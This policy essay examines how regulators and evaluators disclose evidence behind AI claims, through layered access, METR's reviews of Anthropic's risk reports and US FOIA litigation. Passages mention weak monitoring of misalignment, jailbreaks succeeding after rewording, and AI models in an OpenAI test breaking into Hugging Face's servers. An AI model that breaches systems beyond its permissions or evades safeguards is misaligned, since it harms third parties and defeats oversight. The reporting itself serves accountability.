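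A further difficulty is that people with access to secret evidence may still be unable to check it. Deeks (2020) found in *Secrecy Surrogates* that congressional committees, courts and whistleblowers provide only limited checks on the misuse of secrecy. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she adds that judges largely defer to the government on national security. *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from her 2025 book, includes a case in which intelligence officials misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the court that oversees such surveillance, even though its judges were allowed to know the secret.

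Deeks writes about security agencies that use AI, which are harder to oversee than an agency that makes a claim about a hiring tool. An inspector general with one good statistician could probably find a mistake in the hiring analysis, but only if someone thought to check it. Deeks also suggests relying on other insiders, including foreign allies and technology companies. But when the secret evidence is about an AI product, the technology company may be the one accused of harm or one of its competitors.

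### Embarrassment and specific harm

Critics suspect that secrecy mostly protects officials who have made mistakes. Kwoka (2024), in *An Information Commission*, argues that political motives and "institutional protectionism" lead agencies to withhold too much, and that courts have failed to stop them. British figures give this some support. Between 2005 and 2015, people appealed to the UK's Information Commissioner against 213 refusals made under the policy-making exemption, according to the Independent Freedom of Information Commission. He overturned 70 completely and another 20 in part, or 42% in total. But officials had used the exemption about 8,000 times, and the refusals that people appeal may be unusually bad.

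A supporter of confidentiality can admit all this, because an embarrassed official may still have a sound reason for secrecy. The way to find out is to make her state the reason and let someone else check it. Since 2016, US law has let agencies withhold records under most FOIA exemptions only if they reasonably foresee that release would cause harm. The D.C. Circuit does not count fear of embarrassment as such a harm, and it requires the agency to explain how releasing the particular material "would" cause harm, not just how it "could".

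The FBI had tried to justify withholding all its internal deliberations with two general paragraphs saying that disclosure would make staff less candid. The judges found nearly the same wording in an FBI declaration from 2008 and rejected it as a reason to withhold a draft of the inspector general's report. They did let the FBI withhold emails in which senior officials discussed undercover tactics during a crisis, because the harm was plain from the context. In another case that year, US Customs and Border Protection lost after offering only one sentence about employees not feeling "comfortable", according to the Justice Department's *Reporters Comm. for Freedom Press v. U.S. Customs & Border Protect* (2021).

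The FBI case then went back to the trial court. The Justice Department's *Reps. Comm. for Freedom Press v. FBI* (2022) records that the government submitted more detailed declarations there and won the right to withhold the draft report. Only the explanation had improved, since the report was the same. That may be how the test should work, but it may also mean that agencies can pass it by using more skilled lawyers.

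To make a specific case for withholding part of its analysis of the hiring tool, the agency would name the page, rather than say only that releasing the analysis "could reveal commercial information and discourage frank discussion". Suppose Appendix C lists how heavily the tool counts each gap in a person's employment. The vendor keeps those weights on a restricted server, and two competitors who sell to the same employers could copy them. The agency would withhold Appendix C until the vendor publishes or abandons the weights, and release everything else, including the totals by age and type of post. A judge could check each of these statements, and the claim would fail if the vendor had already presented the weights at a trade fair.

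## The case for showing different audiences different amounts

Supporters of layered disclosure argue that the harm from releasing a document depends on who reads it. Appendix C, which lists the weights inside the hiring tool, would hurt the vendor only if a competitor read it. A statistician who had signed a confidentiality agreement could study it without harming the vendor. An agency that publishes a document makes it available to anyone who might misuse it, but withholding it from everyone also excludes readers who might have found a mistake.

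They therefore want the agency to decide separately what each audience gets from each layer of evidence. For the hiring tool, the decisions might look like this:

| Evidence | Public | Vetted reviewers | Vendor | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Rejection rates by age and type of post | The same | The same, some days before the announcement | The same |
| Method | An outline | All of it | Enough to check the figures | All of it |
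| Data | Totals only | All 10,000 records, on the agency's computers | A list of the applications the agency counted | Any record in dispute, under seal |
| Source material | A list of what the agency holds | All of it | Whatever the agency relies on, minus anything that identifies the former employee | Any document in dispute, under seal |

Under this approach, at least one person outside the agency sees the whole file and can check the analysis, which nobody could do if everyone got only half of it.

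People who hold the other two views can accept parts of the table. Someone who wants publication by default may welcome letting reviewers see evidence that the agency has proved it cannot publish, and Scalia's trust in judges and legislators was already a form of layering. The three sides disagree mostly about the public column, where supporters of layers would often settle for a fixed minimum as long as someone trustworthy sees the rest.

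### Qualified transparency

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale called a version of this idea "qualified transparency" in a 2010 article about internet companies. Outsiders could usually see a company's secret software only by suing. Pasquale wanted government agencies to develop enough expertise to "look under the hood" themselves. They would get full access in return for a legal duty to keep what they saw confidential. *High-risk AI transparency?* (Söderlund, 2025) traces how the idea later spread to AI.

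Other scholars proposed similar arrangements with different inspectors. Margot Kaminski suggested a board of technical experts who could read the source code and training data and interview the data scientists. Andrew Tutt wanted a single US agency for algorithms, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale considered giving the role to non-governmental organisations.

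Söderlund argues that the EU's AI Act has written qualified transparency into law, because it gives oversight bodies broad access to information about AI systems and requires them to keep it confidential. She is less sure that it will work, because many companies will assess their own compliance and national authorities will have a great deal to oversee. Full access also removes only the legal obstacle to understanding a system. That is enough for a simple decision tree that its owner has kept secret, but even the people who built a large neural network may not understand it.

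In most of these proposals the company has the secrets and the regulator is the trusted outsider, which does not help a reader who wants to know whether the regulator is right. In one of Pasquale's own examples, from 2012, the FTC was examining whether Google had manipulated its search results to favour its own services. The agency closed the investigation despite a recommendation to sue. Its brief public explanation was that the changes that pushed some websites down the results could "plausibly be viewed as an improvement". Pasquale suspected that politically appointed commissioners had overruled the recommendation.

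The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 over similar allegations. European competition law is different, so the fine doesn't prove that the FTC was wrong. But the FTC had examined Google's inner workings, and outsiders still could not tell why it had decided as it did. Layered disclosure has to go further than Pasquale and let somebody examine the regulator's evidence and reasoning too.

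Söderlund says that for qualified transparency to work, the people with access need technical knowledge, an understanding of the system's social effects, and independence from outside pressure, and someone must be able to impose sanctions. The last condition is hard to meet when the subject is a regulator, because a reviewer is unlikely to have the power to fine an agency like the FTC. A law could instead require the agency to respond publicly to a critical review within, say, 30 days.

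### Canada's guidance for evaluators

ISED's guidance applies layers to model evaluations. It is advice that nobody enforces, and it covers companies and independent testers as well as governments.

Everyone should learn why the evaluator ran the test, how it measured the result, which model version and settings it used, how uncertain the result is, and what ties the evaluator has to the developer. These details can change what a finding means. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request the first time may give in after a user rewords it hundreds of times, so a regulator that calls the chatbot safe has to say which situation it tested. If the evaluator used another AI model to grade the answers, ISED wants it to publish the grader's instructions and say how far humans checked the grading. A grader that regularly mistook refusals for answers would skew the result.

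The item about uncertainty takes some arithmetic. ISED's model scored 83 out of 100 and its rival scored 87. The standard error of a score, the typical size of its chance variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. This is √(0.83 × 0.17/100), or about 3.8 percentage points, for the first model and about 3.4 for the rival. The standard error of the gap between them is √(3.8² + 3.4²), or about 5. A 95% interval for the true gap extends roughly twice that far on either side of the observed 4 points, from 6 points in the first model's favour to 14 in the rival's.

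If the models had scored the same percentages on 1,000 questions, the interval would run from about 1 to 7 points, and the rival would probably be better. Readers therefore need to know the number of questions, which the regulator can publish without revealing the questions themselves. This calculation treats the two scores as separate samples. If both models answered the same questions, a reviewer who could see the individual answers might be able to narrow the interval, which is one reason to show reviewers more than the public sees.

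ISED would keep three kinds of material from the public, and for each it suggests something to release instead:

- Some test sets contain dangerous information, such as correct answers to questions about making weapons. The evaluator can describe how it built and validated the set, and perhaps invent harmless examples.
- Records of successful attacks on a model's safeguards would work as an instruction manual. The public can have a general description from which nobody could work out the prompts.
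- Ordinary test questions are at risk of contamination. The evaluator can publish some questions and hold back the rest as a control.

The control works by comparing scores on the published and hidden questions. Suppose a later model gets 95% of the published questions right but only 75% of the hidden ones, although both sets are equally hard. It has probably seen the published questions in training, so the 75% is the more reliable measure of its ability.

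The guidance distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations can get more sensitive details, and developers may get the full list of weaknesses so that they can fix them. This suits an institute that tests a model with the developer's cooperation. It works less well when a regulator accuses the developer, because the developer gets the most detail and may want to hide evidence. The guidance also does not mention courts as an audience. An enforcement agency would need extra rules about what the accused company sees and when, such as rules on access to the file.

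### Cuts, delays and reading rooms

Redaction is the simplest way to make a public version. An official marks each passage she wants to remove and writes beside it the reason and how long that reason will apply. Someone outside her team then checks the cuts against the reasons, as a judge could for Appendix C.

A delay works well for information that only needs to stay secret for a while. The delay can be fixed, like the five years the Federal Reserve waits before publishing its transcripts, or it can last until a particular event. A regulator could publish test questions when it retires the test, or the details of an attack once the company has blocked it. Tying release to an event fits the reason for the secrecy better, but officials could avoid publishing a test by never quite retiring it. So there should also be a deadline, perhaps three years, after which the agency must release the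 information or persuade someone else that it shouldn't.

Some records will never be safe to publish because they are about people. An agency can set up a secure reading room for these. A researcher applies with a question, declares any conflicts of interest and signs a confidentiality agreement. She works on a computer without an internet connection and takes nothing away until staff have checked it. If her table shows that only one 61-year-old accountant in a small town applied for a job, the staff merge that row with others. She can then publish her findings, even if they show that the agency made a mistake.

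The weak point of reading rooms is the check on what researchers take out, because staff could hold back a table that embarrasses the agency. Staff should be allowed to remove only personal details and named secrets, and researchers should be able to appeal. Reading rooms also favour people who have time to apply and travel, usually academics rather than rejected job applicants.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

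An organisation can also ask an independent reviewer to examine all the evidence and publish a verdict, instead of waiting for researchers to apply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done this for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR was checking a company's claims about its own models, whereas a regulator makes claims about other organisations' models. Their biases may differ too, because a company has an interest in finding little risk and a regulator that has accused someone may be tempted to find too much. But both have evidence they don't want to publish, so the reviews are still a useful trial of the method.

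In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and kept a fuller version inside the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the part about misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers didn't intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and much less because of safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence.

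The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful, skilled reader of the public version would have thought too highly of the monitoring. This is good evidence that a vetted reviewer can add something, and it should worry anyone who relies on a public summary alone.

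Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed during the publication process.

A later assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, went less smoothly. By then Anthropic had given six METR employees company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The public risk report had described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a factor above two described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public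 wording was probably true, but readers could not tell from it how close the figure was to two.

METR also reached a conclusion that Anthropic may not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

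In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to protect information that could help other AI developers. Readers therefore had to take much of the assessment on trust. The reviewers printed a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the protected information. A regulator that promises a reason for every redaction will sometimes have the same difficulty.

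A reviewer should assess both whether a regulator's claim is true and whether the regulator's evidence supports it. An agency that is right about one hiring tool by luck will probably use the same method on the next one, and could then be wrong. An earlier review assessed both questions. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a survey about the use of the company's models, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk in question was very low, but on the basis of other evidence, including its own tests. It wrote that the report alone would probably have led it to disagree.

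### Who picks the reviewers

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. He adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

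He wrote this in September 2026, before METR published the findings about monitoring and research speed. Those findings make it hard to believe that METR just repeats what Anthropic wants to hear. But they don't fully answer his objection, because nobody outside can tell which criticisms a friendlier reviewer would leave out, and a company that dislikes a reviewer's verdict can still decline to arrange another review.

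A regulator that picks its own reviewers can choose people who usually agree with it and never invite back a reviewer who disagreed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and rules out owning shares in the company. In a young field, expertise and independence probably conflict, since many of the people who best understand a biological test will have worked with the institute that designed it.

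Supporters of layers can reply that someone other than the agency should choose the reviewer, such as a court or a legislature's auditor. In the hiring case, the vendor and a group representing older workers could each name one statistician, and those two could name a third. The law would fix the budget and access in advance, so the agency could not end the review after an unfavorable draft. This would address most of Gyges's complaint about revocable access. It would do less about social ties, though a reviewer can at least declare them, as METR did.

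### Verdicts that readers cannot check

When a rejected applicant hears that an expert has found the agency's analysis sound, she has to trust the expert as well as the agency. Brinsa complains that in METR's case the public got the conclusion without the evidence. A small group of reviewers may also miss problems that a larger group would find.

Suppose the analysis contains a mistake that a vetted reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing. If two reviewers work separately, at least one of them will catch it 84% of the time. If the agency publishes everything and 200 people read it, each with a 1% chance of noticing, at least one of them will catch it 87% of the time. With 20 readers, that falls to 18%. So two good reviewers can do about as well as 200 readers and much better than 20, and a dull technical appendix may not attract many readers. The 84% is optimistic, however, because reviewers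 with the same training tend to miss the same things.

Reviewers can make their verdicts easier to trust by telling readers what evidence was withheld from the public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists the nonpublic evidence that the reviewers saw, including five passages missing from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot review of four AI companies, notes redactions only where they were important to METR's conclusions. Both practices help readers judge how much is missing, but the second is weaker because it relies on the reviewer's judgment of what is important.

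Having a different team repeat the test would be better still, because they may find mistakes that don't show up in the paperwork. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

### A public version that shrinks

Once vetted people can see everything, a regulator has less reason to work on the version for everyone else. Each cut to that version may look reasonable on its own. A lawyer removes a paragraph to be safe, a press officer removes the error margin because it confuses people, and after a few rounds the public version is little more than a press release. The legislators who might have objected have already been briefed privately. The people with the most at stake, such as the applicants whom the tool rejected, see only the public version.

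The obvious defence is a fixed public minimum, which officials could not bargain away in individual cases. A regulator could publish most of ISED's list with little difficulty. The Snap announcement would not have met such a minimum, because it gave no details of the alleged harm. The reviewer could also judge the public version itself. METR made this kind of judgement in its remark about "roughly two", which gave readers a better idea of the figure without releasing the records behind it.

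Deadlines would help with both this problem and the problem of trust. If an agency had to release its withheld material after three years unless an outside body agreed to an extension, officials would write the public version knowing that readers would later compare it with the original. Outsiders could also check old verdicts and count how often each reviewer had been right. A deadline would not work for instructions for making a pathogen, which may have to stay secret permanently, and three years would be too long for a job applicant to wait.

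## What United States law requires agencies to disclose

No American law requires regulators to publish the evidence behind everything they say about AI. When an agency writes a rule, it must disclose the studies it relied on while the public can still comment on the rule. It generally has no such duty for a warning, a research report or a blog post, and anyone who wants to see the analysis behind one usually has to request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

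### The studies behind a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires a federal agency to announce a proposed rule and let the public comment on it. Its rulemaking section does not mention studies or data. Judges added the requirement to disclose them, most famously in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The EPA had based its limits on dust from new cement plants partly on tests at existing plants, but manufacturers did not get the detailed results and procedures in time to comment on them. The D.C. Circuit sent the limits back to the EPA, objecting to rules based on data that are, to a critical degree, "known only to the agency".

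An agency also has to disclose the whole of a study it relies on. In the early 2000s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wrote rules for sending broadband over power lines, which amateur radio operators feared would interfere with their signals. The FCC released five studies from its engineers' field tests with parts blacked out, saying it had not relied on those parts. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), the D.C. Circuit ruled that an agency cannot "cherry-pick" a study, and told the FCC to release the full versions and take comments on them. The radio operators had to show only that they had something useful to say about the hidden pages, not that those pages would have changed the rule.

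If an agency relied on its study of 10,000 applications to write a rule for all hiring software, it would probably have to publish the breakdown by type of post along with the headline figures, in time for vendors to comment.

The duty covers the studies an agency uses, but not necessarily the raw data behind other people's studies. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit let the EPA rely on published research about air pollution without obtaining the researchers' data, and accepted that demanding the data for every study would be impractical. So an agency that based a chatbot rule on a university's study of teenagers would have to disclose the study, but it probably wouldn't have to obtain the teenagers' conversations. This standard is more forgiving than the EPA's short-lived 2021 rule.

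Some judges doubt that courts had the power to create this duty. In the radio case, Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, accepted that precedent bound him but wrote that the doctrine stood on "a shaky legal foundation". The Supreme Court had ruled in 1978 that judges may not add to the procedures Congress requires for rulemaking. Defenders of the doctrine reply that Congress did require a chance to comment, and that people cannot comment usefully on a study they have not seen. I see no problem with that as policy, and Kavanaugh allowed that the doctrine might make sense as policy in some cases. But if the Supreme Court takes up the question, it could still narrow the strongest disclosure duty in American law.

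### Asking an agency to correct itself

The Information Quality Act, which Congress passed as part of a spending law in December 2000, requires federal agencies to have standards for the quality of the information they publish and a procedure for affected people to request corrections. A company can use the act to object to a warning or a research report. Under White House guidelines, influential scientific information should also be transparent enough for a qualified outsider to reproduce the results.

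The hiring vendor could therefore ask the agency to correct a misleading comparison of rejection rates. A group representing older workers could use the same procedure if it thought a report understated the harm. A careful reply from the agency might reveal much about its method.

But the agency itself judges the complaint and hears any appeal. The guidelines do not cover press releases or documents in enforcement cases, so an announcement like the FTC's about Snap probably falls outside them. Courts have given little help either. The Salt Institute, a trade group, and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted the data from a government-funded trial that officials had cited when they advised people to eat less salt. In their case, a federal appeals court in Virginia ruled in 2006 that the act gives nobody a legal right to information or to its correctness, so a company that complains under the act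 cannot use it to force an agency to release its evidence.

### How a FOIA request becomes a lawsuit

Anyone can file a FOIA request without giving a reason. According to the FTC's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) & Privacy Act (PA) Handbook* (2025), the law's goal is to make all federal agency records available unless release would cause "a specific harm". This is close to publication by default, except that someone has to request the records first.

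FOIA applies only to existing records, and the FTC notes that an agency does not have to create a record or analyse information to answer a question. An agency may therefore give nothing to someone who asks why it thinks a chatbot is dangerous. Someone who asks for the test results behind a particular announcement may get them, or be told that the agency has none.

The agency normally has 20 working days to decide what it will release, and ten more in unusual circumstances. A requester who needs the records urgently can ask for expedited processing, and the agency has ten days to decide whether to grant it. If the agency refuses to release a record, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue in federal court. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can usually sue at once.

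In court, the agency has to prove that an exemption applies. But the requester cannot see the documents, so she cannot tell whether the agency has described them fairly. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had this problem in the early 1970s when he wanted the government's reports on how federal agencies managed their staff. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the D.C. Circuit told the government to itemise what it was withholding and match each part with an exemption. Lawyers now call such a list a Vaughn index.

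In the hiring case, an index entry might describe record 14 as a six-page memo from an analyst to her manager, dated March 3, comparing rejection rates by type of post. If the agency claimed Exemption 5 for the memo, the requester could reply that rejection rates are facts, which that exemption often does not protect. A judge can read the memo in private to settle the point, but judges often decide from the index and officials' sworn statements.

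Agencies generally don't have to produce an index of the records they withhold until they are in court. Requesters can ask for one earlier, as Protect Democracy did in the letters it published as *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). It also asked any agency that could not separate the exempt passages from the rest of a document to state what proportion was exempt and how the exempt material was spread through the document. A judge can use that information to tell a document that is mostly exempt from one with only a short exempt passage.

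### What agencies can withhold

Five of FOIA's nine exemptions cover most of the evidence behind a claim about AI. (A sixth, for personal privacy, would protect the job applicants' records.)

Exemption 7 covers records that an agency compiled for law enforcement, if releasing them could cause one of six listed kinds of harm. While the case against the hiring vendor was open, the agency could withhold nearly everything that might help the vendor interfere with the case. Once the case was over, the agency could still withhold the former employee's identity. It could also withhold its exact comparison if publishing that would help other vendors evade the law.

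Exemption 5 protects internal documents that a private party could not normally obtain in a lawsuit against the agency. One of its protections covers frank discussion, but only in records less than 25 years old. The wildlife agencies used this protection in the Sierra Club case. A broader protection covers material that staff prepare because they expect a lawsuit. The FTC notes that this broader protection covers the facts in those documents as well as the lawyers' opinions.

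In the hiring case, if staff ran the 10,000-record analysis as part of a general study, the agency would probably have to release the totals. If they ran it because they expected to sue the vendor, the agency could withhold all of it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983, in a case about FTC records on an encyclopedia seller, that this protection continues after the lawsuit ends.

An agency may lose Exemption 5 protection for an internal memo if it publicly adopts the memo as the explanation for a final decision. This rule is sensible because the memo then states the agency's actual policy. But it also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the public explanation short and avoid mentioning any memo.

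Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. For decades, courts commonly asked whether release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food stamp payments, and a grocers' trade group objected. The court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether the promise is always necessary.

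An internal report showing that the vendor's tool rejected older applicants could meet this test even though it would be useless to a competitor, because the vendor keeps it as private as its code. The 2016 amendment to FOIA may restore part of the old requirement, since an agency must now foresee harm from releasing a record before withholding it. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York held, in a case about drug trial records, that the harm must be to the company's commercial or financial interests. Some trial judges have instead treated the loss of confidentiality itself as sufficient harm. Which standard a court applies could decide many requests for AI companies' test results. Exemption 4 has also been at issue in the dispute over Tesla's crash data.

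Exemption 3 applies when another law forbids disclosure, and several such laws cover the FTC. Section 6(f) of the FTC Act requires it to protect trade secrets and other confidential commercial information that it gets from businesses. Sections 21(b) and 21(f) protect what a company hands over under a compulsory demand, or voluntarily when the FTC could have issued one. So the vendor's emails would be exempt from disclosure even if they had no commercial value. Much of this also restricts the agency itself, so an FTC official who wants to publish a company's secrets to defend an accusation may have no power to do so.

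The foreseeable-harm test does not apply to Exemption 3. In one ruling on export-control records, reported by FOIA Advisor, the court also said that an agency need not separate out the harmless parts of records it properly withholds under this exemption, though it added that the agency had looked for such parts. Requesters therefore often argue about whether the other law qualifies for the exemption, and the Department of Justice marks the statutes on its list that courts have disagreed about.

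Exemption 1 covers classified information about defence and foreign relations. The information must be "properly classified" under the president's executive order on classification (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The order forbids classifying information to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment. However, judges usually defer to officials about whether a release would endanger the country, so a requester has a better chance of winning by showing that officials made a procedural mistake.

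FOIA requires disclosure by default, but these exemptions keep most enforcement evidence largely confidential. If the FTC investigated the hiring tool, the public would get roughly what the agency chose to announce, plus anything it filed openly in court. A requester would have better prospects with a research report or a general warning, because staff did not write it for a lawsuit and the facts behind it may come from public sources.

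### EPIC and the predictive policing report

In 2014 the US Attorney General, Eric Holder, asked the commission that writes federal sentencing guidelines to review risk assessments, which use factors such as age, employment history and criminal record to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Holder warned that basing sentences on characteristics a person cannot change might worsen "unwarranted and unjust disparities". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, wanted the records behind the government's public claim about harm from algorithms.

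EPIC filed its request with the Justice Department in June 2016 and sued in March 2017. That October the department released hundreds of pages, including emails that confirmed the existence of a 2014 report about "predictive policing", the use of data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it (EPIC, 2017). The department had written the report for the White House and refused to release it. Even a disappointing release can help a requester, because without the emails EPIC would not have known which document to seek.

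The department relied on the presidential communications privilege, which is part of Exemption 5. It protects documents that a president or his close advisers ask for or receive while making decisions. It is broader than the ordinary protection for internal discussion because it can cover a whole document, including the facts, and final documents as well as drafts. Judge Trevor McFadden accepted the claim and ruled for the department in August 2018, according to the Department of Justice's *Appellee's Motion for Summary Affirmance* (2018).

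On appeal, EPIC argued that neither the D.C. Circuit nor the Supreme Court had ever let an agency invoke this privilege by itself in a FOIA case. EPIC (2019) also stressed the public importance of the subject. The department asked the appeals court to uphold McFadden's decision without full argument, and the court refused in March 2019. The refusal meant that the question deserved a proper hearing, but it did not settle whether EPIC was right.

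The two sides settled, so the hearing never resolved the question. According to EPIC (2020), the department released the report and agreed to pay the group's legal fees. McFadden, the only judge who ruled on the privilege, had sided with the government. Other agencies making the same claim can still cite that ruling, though other judges need not follow it.

The report turned out to warn clearly about sentencing people on the basis of "historical data about other people". It also said that a model that seems neutral can pick up biases from its data. Techdirt's *FOIA'ed DOJ Report Points Out The Downsides Of Relying On 'Predictive Policing'* (2020) notes that some forecasting projects had seen an immediate drop in the crimes they targeted, but that the report had no data on whether the drop lasted or offenders had simply moved elsewhere. A police department deciding in 2016 whether to buy such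 software would have wanted to know that.

Releasing these passages seems unlikely to have stopped advisers from speaking frankly to a president. The government can fairly reply that the privilege also protects frankness in future reports, but the case for secrecy had become much weaker by the time the department handed over the report, three years after Barack Obama left office.

### The framework for reviewing new models

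The presidential communications privilege has come up again in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, a September 2026 lawsuit about the government's framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release. An executive order of June 2, 2026 directed agencies to develop classified benchmarks for deciding which models to cover, along with a voluntary framework for working with developers. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a covered model, and selected "trusted partners" could use it before everyone else.

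The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on White House meetings said that the framework covered only closed models, which developers do not release for anyone to download and run. A covered model also had to have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but there was no clear definition of "state-of-the-art".

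On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, its legal basis, the terms of participation and the participants' names. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a new government clearinghouse for reports of software vulnerabilities. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks, the thresholds or any model's test results. Its lawsuit concerns the rules for judging models, so the public would not learn how any model scored even if the group won completely.

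The rules are still worth knowing. A company left off the government's list of trusted partners cannot find out why, and Protect Democracy argues that nobody can check whether officials chose the partners for public reasons or as a favour. People can suspect favouritism without evidence of misconduct, because the same secrecy would hide good decisions. An outside expert who saw the procedure might also notice a type of danger that it missed.

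None of the four agencies produced any records in August. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science policy office told Protect Democracy to submit its request another way, and the Commerce and Treasury Departments did not answer the request for expedited processing in time. The group sued on September 1 and asked the court to order the records released by the end of the month.

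The science policy office then released the 132 pages that Marcus wrote about, with almost everything redacted. He could learn little more than that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. The group received these records about the framework but not the framework itself.

On September 15 the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories of record, including the text of the framework. On October 30 the government refused to release anything in them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite an agreement with the group in September. The government's letter and Vaughn index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes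 record by record, list 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 27 emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model early | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government also said it could not separate out any part of these records for release. The index lists nothing describing the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although the group had asked for them.

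The claim that the framework is classified is surprising because The Next Web reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. A White House official reportedly said of unclassified material that "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official may have been wrong, the final text may include classified passages, or the government may have classified the document later. The executive order on classification allows officials to classify a document after a FOIA request arrives, but only one document at a time and under the direction of a senior official. A judge could ask when the government classified the framework and who approved the classification, without deciding how dangerous the text is.

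For Exemption 3, the government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. Some of what the AI companies sent may qualify. The law less clearly covers a procedure that the government wrote itself, especially the parts about when a developer hands over a model and who keeps what confidential.

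Exemption 5's ordinary protection for internal debate is a weak basis for withholding a final framework, because it does not cover settled policy. The presidential privilege could cover the framework, but that privilege exists to protect confidential advice to a president. For that reason, a federal judge in Washington in 2013 ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign development that the government had circulated widely within the executive branch. The AI framework has apparently gone outside the government, to the companies that are supposed to follow it. The government has a much more conventional case for withholding the draft executive order, because it is a draft and includes discussion with government lawyers.

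I think the government's strongest case is for withholding the names of the trusted partners. It says the names came from customer lists that AI companies submitted in confidence, and such lists are often confidential under *Argus Leader*. A hacker might also want to know which organisations have early access to a powerful model. But the government itself decides which customers to approve, and officials could perhaps release the selection criteria, or the number of partners in each industry, without naming anyone. However, FOIA would not require them to create a new document with those figures.

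No judge appears to have ruled on any of these exemptions yet. The 132 redacted pages revealed less than the index, which shows that a seven-page framework exists and what the government calls it.

### What a late release is worth

Protect Democracy argued that it needed the records quickly because each new model goes through the review under rules nobody outside can see. It wrote in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) that a later judgment, "however favorable", could not restore the chance to influence decisions already made. It pointed to California legislators voting on AI standards at the end of their session, and to investors making commitments they could not reverse. Congress also had to decide by September 30 whether to extend the 2015 cybersecurity law on which GOLD EAGLE depends, and the refusal letter came a month after that date.

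The group contrasted this with the response to an incident in July 2026, when AI models in a test at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research an analysis based on roughly 1,300 transcripts. Outside researchers could start studying the failure at once, but they could not check whether the government's review would have caught it. The comparison slightly favours OpenAI, because a company investigating its own accident chooses what to publish and does not have to protect anyone else's secrets. Still, it shows that a detailed account of a dangerous incident need not take years.

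FOIA requests often take much longer than the 20 working days the law allows. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that people filed a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal 2025, up by a million from a decade earlier, and that the backlog also reached a record. Even simple requests to the Education Department took 171 days on average. Many reporters have stopped using the law for work with a shorter deadline than a book.

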